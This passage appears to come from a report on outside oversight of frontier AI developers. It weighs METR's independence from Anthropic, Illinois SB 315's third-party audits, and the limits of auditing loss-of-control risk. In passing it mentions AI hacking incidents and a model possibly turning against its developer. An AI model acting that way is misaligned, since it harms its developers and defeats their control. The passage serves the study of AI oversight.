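*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues against relying on METR, on the grounds that it has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest.

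The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic, since it sharply criticised the company's methods and Anthropic did not use its veto. But the fact that Anthropic had a veto supports the point about authority. A bank cannot send its government supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. Illinois has taken a step towards outside checks that a developer cannot refuse. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note.

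Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor can check whether a firewall blocks a connection or whether staff answered an alarm within 30 minutes, but even with full access must still rely on expert judgement about whether a model would turn against its developer.

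Involving outside assessors can improve the evidence before they reach any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts revealing its fourth hacking incident while assembling material to share with METR. The bug-repairing team could get some of the same benefit with little effort by asking an engineer from another department to go through its safety case and request the records behind every entry in the evidence column.
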